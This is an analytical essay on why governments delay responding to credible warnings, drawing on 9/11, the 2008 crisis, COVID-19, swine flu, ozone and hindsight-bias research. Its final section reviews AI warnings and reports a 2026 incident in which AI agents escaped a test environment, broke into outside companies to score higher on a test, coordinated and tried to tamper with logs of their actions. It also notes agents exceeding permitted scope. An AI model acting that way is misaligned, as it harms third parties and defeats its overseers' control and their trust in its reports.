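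Before the September 11 attacks, agreeing on what to do was the slowest step in the policy against al Qaeda abroad. The officials who read Clarke's January memo accepted that al Qaeda was dangerous, though perhaps not how dangerous, and still took 222 days to hold the meeting he had asked for. The government never got past the first step, believing the warning, when the threat was an attack inside the United States. Few officials expected one, so they did not debate how to protect the country.

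In the financial crisis, officials were slowest to believe warnings about a collapse of the banking system. Rajan described such a collapse 1,115 days before Lehman failed, and senior officials were still calling the subprime trouble contained in the summer of 2007. By contrast, Fed staff had identified abuses in mortgage lending and drafted a remedy by 2000, but their superiors did not agree to a similar rule until July 2008. The rule took another 444 days to come into force, the longest any of the three governments took to carry out a major measure.

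In the UK's response to COVID-19, the slowest step was again believing the warning. Ministers knew in February how bad the worst case could be, but they did not believe the virus was already spreading widely in the UK. Once they did, they took three days to agree on advice and ten to agree on a legal order. Carrying out the order took little time, because a lockdown depends mainly on an announcement and people's willingness to follow it.

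### Signals hidden in noise

Much of the research on neglected warnings began with the Japanese attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the United States was so unprepared even though its codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages. Her answer depends on distinguishing signals, which are clues to what the enemy will do, from noise, the much larger mass of misleading or irrelevant information.

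The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* summarizes the book's evidence. No person or agency ever had all the signals at once. The few officials who saw the decoded messages saw them only briefly, and each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. Reports from the Pacific competed for attention with a large number of reports from Europe. The military had already gone on alert in June, July and October 1941. In the last days before the attack, officials expected Japan to strike somewhere by sea, but none of their lists of likely targets included Pearl Harbor.

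The reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, admired Wohlstetter's book but found its conclusions too gloomy, because he thought American intelligence had fixed many of these weaknesses since the war. The summer of 2001 suggests he was too optimistic. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes that legal and cultural barriers still kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. Wohlstetter did not expect better intelligence to provide certainty, and she wanted governments to make plans that would work without certainty.

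The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to her book, took a wider view of what causes surprise. In the passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he includes procrastination, long internal disagreements, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He adds that people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. Clearer signals would not remove any of these problems.

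### Leaders who hear the warning and dismiss it

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the worst failures come less from analysts who overlook evidence than from leaders who hear a correct estimate and reject it. The evidence is nearly always ambiguous, so leaders can fit it to what they already expect. They are also short of time. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, Betts never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

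Betts therefore doubted that reorganising the agencies would help. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 took Israel by surprise, reformers proposed that Israel should appoint an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, strengthen research at the foreign ministry and create a central office for estimates. Betts noted that the United States already had an equivalent of each, and its intelligence had failed in 1973 too. Leaders also soon learn to discount anyone appointed to argue against the prevailing view, because disagreeing is that person's job. In his later book *Surprise Attack*, Betts compared Pearl Harbor with the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and again put most of the blame on the disbelief of political leaders.

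Leaders may disbelieve a warning because accepting it would force them to make a hard decision. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) stresses this burden in discussing efforts to stop conflicts before they turn violent, a field in which early warning is widely considered essential. The decision may be expensive, or lose the leader allies or public support. It is easier to question the source or ask for another report, and each of these steps looks responsible when taken alone.

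If this is right, leaders should accept warnings much faster when the response demands little. The three crises fit this prediction quite well. In response to vague or unconfirmed reports, the US government tightened airport screening in December 1998 and put its forces abroad on alert in June 2001, and Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan. Governments needed far more than a warning before they invaded Afghanistan or closed a national economy.

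### Predictable surprises and the voters

Bazerman and Watkins's 2004 book *Predictable Surprises* combines several of these causes. A predictable surprise, in their sense, is an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had the information they needed to foresee it. Bazerman (2006) counts the September 11 attacks as one, and groups the barriers to action as cognitive, organisational and political. Istari's *Predictable Surprises* gives examples of each: people think that things are better than they are and give too much weight to the present (cognitive); departments hold separate parts of the information (organisational); and leaders listen too much to some groups and too little to others (political).

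Governments also have to pay for prevention long before it brings any benefit. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, applied the idea to the storm that flooded New Orleans in 2005, and observed that people struggle to stay prepared for something unlikely to happen on any given day.

Almost any disaster looks predictable once it has happened, which weakens the concept of a predictable surprise. The concept fits the poor state of airport screening before the September 11 attacks, which officials had known about for years, better than it fits the plot itself, which nobody had pieced together. Watkins called the subprime crisis a predictable surprise in an article of 17 December 2007, according to MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*. The mortgage market had broken down by then, but Lehman's failure was nine months away.

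The best quantitative evidence on political barriers comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for 3,141 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government spent more there on disaster relief or preparedness. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings.

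| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Gain for the president's party if spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | 0.77 percentage points | none detectable |
| Future damage prevented by an extra $1 | none detectable | about $15 |

On these estimates, a president's party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending did far more to limit later damage but earned no votes. The $15 estimate is less certain than the voting result. About $7 of it is damage prevented within a single four-year election cycle, and the rest depends on assumptions about interest rates and how fast flood defences and similar projects wear out. It is also an average, so the next project might be worth less.

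Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one president's term, which suggests that delayed benefits are not the reason. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. They may therefore be responding more to the payments than to the help itself. Very little preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid that way.

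Either way, a politician who wants to be re-elected has little reason to spend on prevention. Officials at the federal disaster agency told the researchers that it had shifted its focus towards relief partly because critics of its response to earlier disasters had concentrated on failures to help victims.

### Better evidence or visible harm

If noise is the main cause of delay, better evidence should shorten it even when nobody has been hurt, whereas if incentives are the main cause, evidence will change little until voters can see the harm. The two explanations are hard to separate because harm provides evidence as well as changing incentives. Lehman's failure showed officials how fragile the banks were and also gave them a much stronger incentive to act. The most informative episodes are those that brought new evidence with little change in incentives, or the reverse.

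The millennium alert of 1999 supports Wohlstetter's explanation, because the arrests in Jordan gave the US government specific evidence and it acted within days, although nobody had died. Similarly, the UK changed course in March 2020 after new estimates of case numbers, about a week after the first death in England. But British ministers could also see what was happening in Italy's hospitals, so the new estimates were not the only reason for the change.

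Al Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole* in October 2000 killed American sailors but gave the US government little new information about the group. Eleven months later, the government still had not settled on a response. The incentive explanation would suggest that the deaths should have had more effect. If visible harm is what moves governments to act, it apparently has to be on a much larger scale.

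The mortgage rules are the clearest case of a delay that noise does not explain. The Fed knew by late 2005 that its protections reached almost no subprime loans, but it did not adopt a stronger rule until 2008. Voters do not explain the delay well either, because the Fed's governors are not elected. For years, despite the evidence, officials feared that a stronger rule would stop honest lending.

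COVID-19 is also evidence against noise as the main cause of delay. The WHO sent every government the same alarm on the same day, yet Taiwan had already acted and the UK waited for weeks. Costs seem to explain part of the difference, since wealthy countries with more trade and tourism to lose let cases rise further before acting, as George and Holl would expect. The UK did lack good information about its own outbreak, but largely because it was doing so few tests.

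Betts's account seems to fit the three crises best. Leaders received the warnings but gave them too little weight, and they responded to better evidence mainly when it showed that the danger was specific and close. Noise matters most in the domestic failures before September 11, when neither the Phoenix memo nor word of the search for two hijackers reached anyone senior. Noise is probably more important than the table suggests, because the delivery test for a credible warning excludes warnings that were completely lost in the noise.

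Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum from complete failure to full success. The threat reports of summer 2001 succeeded in part, since they led to action abroad but almost none at home.

### What a trigger changes

A trigger changes what leaders can be blamed for. If President Bush had grounded the country's airlines in August 2001 because of a vague report, he would have had to justify the disruption to millions of passengers. After the attacks, he would have had to justify leaving the aircraft in the air, even though grounding them may have been just as disruptive. The votes that presidents gained from relief spending give leaders another reason to respond visibly after harm has happened.

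Opponents also give way, sometimes within days. Two days after the September 11 attacks, Pakistan accepted demands it had refused for years. In 2008 the House of Representatives reversed its vote on the bank rescue within four days. The fall in share prices after the first vote was in effect a second, smaller trigger, because members could see the damage another refusal might do.

Governments under pressure use whatever plans they already have, such as the unfinished directive on al Qaeda in 2001 and the Treasury's outline of a bank rescue in 2008. The UK had no plan for a lockdown and had to design one during the ten days it took to react, when cases were growing fastest.

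A ready plan lets a government act faster, but the plan may not suit the crisis. In 2008, the US Treasury soon gave up its plan to buy bad mortgage assets and bought bank shares instead. The original plan was still useful, because it led Congress to pass a law broad enough to allow the change.

### When waiting is rational

Officials who waited could argue that waiting was right because action was expensive and the evidence was going to improve. This argument is stronger than it may sound after a disaster. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* uses a standard rule for acting on forecasts: take precautions if the probability of the loss is higher than the cost of the precautions divided by the size of the loss. The rule covers a choice between acting now and never acting, but a government can usually also gather more evidence before deciding.

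Draining the old dam in the earlier example would cost £10 million, and its collapse would cost £100 million. There is a 20% chance that the dam is faulty, in which case it will break sooner or later unless the government drains it. An inspection would take a month, cost almost nothing and determine whether the dam is faulty.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% × £100m = £20m |
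| Drain now | £10m |
| Inspect, then drain only if faulty (no risk of collapse during the month) | 20% × £10m = £2m |
| The same, if a faulty dam has a 25% chance of breaking during the month | 20% × (75% × £10m + 25% × £100m) = £6.5m |
| The same, with a 60% chance | 20% × (40% × £10m + 60% × £100m) = £12.8m |

The 20% risk is well above the simple rule's 10% threshold for action, so draining is better than doing nothing. Waiting for the inspection is better still, unless a faulty dam has more than about a 44% chance of breaking within the month. A minister who waits will face an inquiry if the dam breaks, even though waiting may have been the correct decision.

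The argument depends on the danger leaving enough time. Earthquakes are an extreme case. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* explains that alerts may have to go out before anyone knows how strong the earthquake will be. By the time the strength is clear, people have lost the seconds they needed to take cover. An epidemic that doubles every few days is closer to an earthquake in this respect than to a slowly ageing dam.

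The stakes of each warning also matter, and a good record of predictions can hide them. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every forecast of war that reached him, and said he was wrong only twice. Those two errors were presumably the world wars, and no number of correct denials could make up for them.

Cheap precautions weaken the case for simply waiting. Suppose the government can spend £0.5 million to lower the water far enough to keep the dam safe during the inspection. If the chance of a collapse is 25%, inspecting with this precaution has an expected cost of £2.5 million, compared with £6.5 million without it. The government can reasonably delay the expensive step here, but it should lower the water immediately.

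Above all, a government that waits for better evidence has to collect it. The delays in all three crises are hardest to defend on this point, because the FBI did not ask its field offices to look for plots, the UK ran too few tests, and the Fed put off its trial inspections of subprime lenders for about seven years.

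## Is long inaction typical, or does hindsight make it look so?

The September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 were all disasters, so they are a poor sample for judging how governments usually treat warnings. Investigators can find an earlier warning in the records of almost any disaster, but when a government heeds a warning and prevents the disaster, there is no crisis to investigate. The public knows the details of the 1999 millennium alert largely because the 9/11 Commission was investigating the later attacks.

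This section examines whether fast emergency action usually follows long inaction. Choosing cases by their outcome could create this pattern, and hindsight could exaggerate it by changing how researchers judge the warnings in those cases.

### What a study of disasters would see

Suppose governments receive 1,000 credible warnings (all figures here are invented). In 100 cases the danger is real, meaning disaster will follow unless the government acts, and the other 900 are false alarms. Governments can tell the two apart somewhat better than chance, but not reliably.

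| | Real danger | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts early | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Government does not act | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Early action prevents the disaster in 50 of the 60 cases and fails in the other 10. Those 10 disasters and the 40 in which the government had not acted make 50 in total. A researcher who studies only the disasters will report that governments ignored the warning 80% of the time, although they ignored only 40% of the warnings about real dangers.

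More generally, if governments act early on a share *a* of the real dangers, and early action works in a share *e* of those cases, then:

**share of disasters with an ignored warning = (1 − a) / (1 − a × e)**

In the example, *a* is 60% and *e* is five-sixths. If early action always worked, the formula would give 100% for any *a* below 100%, so every disaster would follow an ignored warning even if governments had ignored only one real danger in a hundred. Early action would have to fail every time for the share of disasters that followed an ignored warning to match the share of all real dangers that governments ignored.

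The table also shows that the same decisions can look very different to officials and to an inquiry. Of the 600 decisions not to act, 560 turned out fine, and 340 of the 400 early actions were unnecessary, so an official with this record could sincerely believe that governments overreact.

Waiting times are distorted in the same way, because a warning that a government answers successfully within a week drops out of the sample. Reaction times are distorted less, because a government has a reaction time only after it has faced a trigger, which makes disasters the right place to look. But the three crises are also famous for the size of the response, and a list of famous crises will tend to leave out disasters after which governments did little.

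### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in the 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced him.

Students in Israel read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description.

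Students who read an account without its ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened.

In two further experiments he tested whether people could set their knowledge aside:

| What students had to estimate | Average increase from knowing the outcome |
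|---|---|
| How likely the outcome had been | 10.8 percentage points |
| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who did not know the outcome, had said | 8.7 points |

The last of these tasks resembles the work of an inquiry into what officials should have foreseen. Fischhoff accepts that learning an outcome can sometimes justify a new estimate, since the outcome is evidence. But this cannot excuse the errors in the second and third tasks, where participants were told to answer as someone who did not know the outcome would.

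Later replications of the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect. Both failed replications also examined depressive symptoms, so they may come from the same project. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), draws on a much wider literature and concludes that the bias appears in many experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

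The bias seems real, but its size in this kind of experiment is uncertain. A shift of ten points would not make an obscure threat look obvious. The students in the first experiment also rated how relevant each fact in the description was, on a seven-point scale, and this result may matter more for measuring delays. Students who had read of a British victory gave a score of 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. An investigator who knows the ending will likewise find some memos more relevant than they seemed at the time, and the delay's start date depends on which memo the investigator picks.

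### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In 1976 the US government acted quickly on a credible warning of a flu pandemic that never came. In early February a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died after leaving his sickbed for a forced night march. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and several others had a swine influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person on the base and infected more than 200 recruits. Most of the dates below come from the chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978).

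| Step | Date in 1976 | Days after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| CDC confirms the virus | 13 February | 0 |
| President Ford first hears of the proposed response | 15 March | 31 |
| Ford announces vaccination for all Americans | 24 March | 40 |
| Law provides $135 million | 15 April | 62 |
| Law covers the manufacturers' legal risks | 12 August | 181 |
| First vaccinations | 1 October | 231 |
| Government suspends the programme | 16 December | 307 |

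Ford decided nine days after the matter reached him, without a trigger. One reason for the hurry was that manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters as usual, production could not restart for several months. The CDC also argued, in a memo to the health secretary, that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

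Carrying out the decision took far longer, mainly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress was reluctant to help until August, when an unexplained illness killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. The health secretary told a House subcommittee that swine flu might be the cause, and the subcommittee approved the bill that day. Tests soon ruled out influenza, and the full committee held the bill back. Ford then appealed to Congress on television, and both houses passed it on 10 August. Even in this unusually fast case, a visible scare seems to have helped.

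The swine flu programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). But the virus did not spread, and some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 532 cases among people who had recently had the vaccine. Some would have fallen ill anyway. The study put the extra risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which comes to somewhat more than 400 extra cases among 45 million people.

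False alarms are usually hard to distinguish from disasters that early action prevented, but this was clearly a false alarm because the virus had failed to spread for months before anyone received the vaccine.

The strongest criticism at the time was that the government should have made the vaccine but stored it until the virus reappeared. One member of the CDC's advisory committee favoured this in March, and Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, argued for it publicly in May. Stockpiling would have kept open the option to vaccinate, but officials feared that influenza would spread faster than they could organise vaccinations. That fear was reasonable in March, when little was known about the virus. It was a weaker argument by October, because the CDC had followed up reports of swine flu abroad in July, including in Manila and Taiwan, and all had proved false.

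Sencer directed the CDC in 1976, and the next health secretary dismissed him in February 1977. He and Millar, who also worked on the programme, still maintain that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They have an obvious interest in this view, but it also follows from the simple rule for acting on forecasts when the possible loss is large enough. Other officials could easily have drawn the opposite lesson from Sencer's dismissal.

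### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

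The total delay before the treaty was just over 13 years. If the Antarctic ozone hole was the trigger, the waiting time was almost 11 years and the reaction time 28 months, far longer than in any of the three crises. But the choice of trigger is debatable, because when governments negotiated the treaty, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

The delay did do harm, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and the hole still opens every year. But the hole is shrinking. The *WMO Ozone and UV Bulletin* (World Meteorological Organization, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its peak, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. Without the treaty, rising CFC use would have thinned the ozone layer much further.

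A list of great disasters would leave out swine flu, where action was prompt, and ozone, where governments were slow but still avoided the worst because the danger developed even more slowly. Selecting cases by their outcome can therefore hide long delays as well as short ones, so correcting for it would not necessarily make governments look fast.

### What outbreak records show

Records that aren't limited to famous failures exist mainly for disease outbreaks. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) collected data on 347 outbreaks from the WHO's public bulletins. Outbreaks were discovered a median of 20 days after they began, and the first public notice came a median of 32 days after they began. Regions differed widely, with a median time to discovery of 5 days in the Western Pacific and 27 in Africa.

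Both delays shrank over the period. The rate of discovery improved by about 5.5% a year and the rate of public notice by 2.5%, though progress slowed after 2010. Before mid-2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards none did. The revised International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007, but they cannot fully explain the improvement. When Kluberg and colleagues compared the years before and after other dates, they found the largest improvement around June 2005, two years before the new rules applied. The SARS epidemic of 2003 may have frightened governments into watching more closely.

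More recent figures for Africa are much better. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, found that the median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, but the time from detection to notification rose from 1 day to 4, offsetting part of the gain. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, studied 83 outbreaks in the region in 2024. The median was 4 days to detection, less than a day to notification and 1 more day to the start of a response. In 59% of outbreaks, the response began within two days. The studies use different definitions, so the trend is approximate.

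These are fast responses, and governments seem to act fastest on the most alarming diseases. In Thailand, Watakulsin and colleagues found that 99% of events involving diseases officially classed as "dangerous", such as Ebola and MERS, met the seven-day response target, compared with 83% of all events. Thai law requires officials to report these diseases within 3 hours and investigate within 12. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* analysed 148 outbreaks. Among outbreaks of Ebola-like fevers, 42% met the full 7-1-7 target, compared with only 18% of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases.

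Responses are slower when the threat is unfamiliar or resources are short. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found that Uganda was faster at most stages when it had often faced that type of outbreak. The slowest response in the 2024 African data, 122 days, was to chronic ulcers of unknown origin. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* reported a median of 29 days to detection and a further 55 days until emergency vaccination began, though from very few outbreaks.

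Most of these studies still select on an outcome, because they include only real outbreaks. The Thai study comes closer to a full record, since it covered every infectious-disease event that met the national criteria for a health threat. Slow cases can also be missing from the data. In Liberia, Jetoh and colleagues had timings for 134 of 138 events, and the other four were missing mainly because of severe laboratory delays. Collections of successes are biased in the opposite direction. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Epidemics That Didn't Happen* (2026) presents crises that health services averted, and a reader who saw only those would conclude that governments nearly always act in time.

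### A study that would settle the question

A better study would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers would choose a channel through which warnings reach a government, such as the president's daily intelligence brief, and list every warning as it arrived. They would decide beforehand what makes a warning credible. The people judging credibility should not know what happened next, since Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome even when told to. The researchers would then follow every warning for, say, ten years and record any trigger, decisive action or disaster. A warning still unanswered at the end would stay in the data as a delay of more than ten years, because dropping it would make governments look faster than they are.

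Something like the first step already exists in public health. *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC* describes how the African Union's health agency logged 416 events as it detected them between 2020 and 2022. The agency reports that it began a response within seven days of notification in 2% of events in 2020 and 12% in 2022. These figures are weak evidence about national governments, which handle most outbreaks without the agency, but the log includes events that nobody would otherwise have remembered.

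The hardest part would be separating false alarms from disasters that early action prevented. If researchers assumed that the warnings governments acted on were right as often as the ignored ones, they would undercount the real dangers, because governments tend to act on stronger warnings. In the invented example, 40 of the 600 ignored warnings came true, or about 7%. Applying that rate to the 400 warnings that governments acted on gives about 27 real dangers, when there were actually 60. Researchers could reduce this error by having independent experts estimate each danger's probability when the warning arrives, and then comparing only warnings with similar estimates. They could also compare governments that received the same warning but responded differently, as Taiwan and the UK did in January 2020.

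Nobody seems to have done such a study for warnings of national disasters. It would need hundreds of warnings because few come true, and many of the most important warnings stay secret for decades. Researchers could do a partial version by drawing a random sample of warnings from old archives and hiding the outcomes from those who judge them.

### How much of the claim survives

The evidence does not support the claim that governments usually ignore credible warnings. Three disasters are not enough to show this, and governments typically respond to routine outbreaks within days, though such outbreaks are a best case.

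The three crises still support the narrower claim that governments can leave a credible warning of an unfamiliar danger unanswered for months or years when the response would be expensive. Some of the evidence that this is common does not depend on choosing disasters in hindsight. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but not preparedness comes from thousands of American counties over 16 years. COVID-19 is a disaster chosen in hindsight, but every government received the same WHO alarm, and most waited weeks before taking strict measures. Long inaction is probably common for dangers of this kind, but no existing data show how common.

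The other half of the claim, that governments act fast once they face a trigger, is less likely to be distorted by choosing cases for how they turned out. But it seems to hold mainly when the trigger is sudden and the harm is already visible at home. The ozone hole opened over Antarctica, where almost no one lives, and governments took more than two years to agree on a treaty.

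## Warnings about AI and what governments have done

Governments have received several prominent warnings about advanced AI since 2023. The disaster these warnings describe has not happened, so the delay in responding to them is still growing, and some may turn out to be false alarms. The table applies the three tests for a credible warning and shows the number of days from each warning to 6 December 2026.

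| Warning | Date | Relevant knowledge | Specific enough to act on | Reached those in power | Days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | 1,286 |
| First International AI Safety Report | 29 January 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | 676 |
| OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in by its AI agents | 21 July 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | 138 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 131 |

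### Possible start dates

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the field's best-known scientists signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. The message reached governments, which met at Bletchley Park in England that November and declared that the most advanced AI posed particular risks, including problems of control. But the May statement gave no mechanism, date or remedy, so it resembles the warning that "old dams are dangerous". The 1,286 days are an upper limit on the delay.

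The International AI Safety Report has a much better claim to be an official assessment, because governments asked for it at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By design, the series makes no policy recommendations. The second edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. According to the report, by 2030 AI progress could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

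The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building the most advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

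*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 4% of the three workforces combined. That share is small, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The letter passes all three tests because people with direct knowledge of the work asked a particular government for a particular thing. However, the signatories gave no date for the danger and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

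### The incidents of 2026

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they coordinated and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

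Chan and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute about agents that exceeded their permitted scope during cybersecurity tests. In the institute's test, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted.

Unlike the earlier warnings, which were forecasts, these incidents have already happened. They show that companies can temporarily lose control of their agents. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI progress is about to accelerate, and the agents were apparently trying to pass a test, not to gain power.

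In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), three state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws wrote that such behaviour should be "a warning shot to us all". "Warning shot" seems the right term, because the incidents did not act as a trigger in Washington. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political resistance there. If OpenAI's disclosure is counted as the trigger, the reaction time is 138 days so far, compared with 8 to 26 days in the three past crises.

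### What the United States has done

US policy has changed direction twice since the 2023 statement. In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, nine days before the first International AI Safety Report appeared. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the Trump administration spent a year dismantling Biden's safety measures, then began negotiating new ones with the companies as AI grew more capable.

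The first result was an executive order of 2 June 2026, which asked developers to let the government review their most advanced models before release. It also provides for classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but companies take part voluntarily. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). During the 12-day delay, the review period shrank from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

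Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic believed officials feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other companies' models could find the same software weaknesses.

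The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions, DW reported. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

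The June order is the strongest candidate for decisive action. It was binding, took effect within hours and deprived a large company of its main product. If it counts, the total delay was 1,109 days from the 2023 statement, or 499 days from the first International AI Safety Report. But it responded to a different warning. Officials were worried about people misusing a released model, and the order did nothing to limit the use of AI in building better AI. It also lasted only 18 days. The order is good evidence that the US government can stop the release of a model in an afternoon, but not that it has responded to the danger described in the letter.

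The government took more measures after July, though most were voluntary. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that made four commitments but set no dates. The Speaker of the House of Representatives promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). By 16 October, 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the task force had told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

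The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Subpoenas are compulsory, and the investigation could eventually force changes, but so far the commission has only gathered information.

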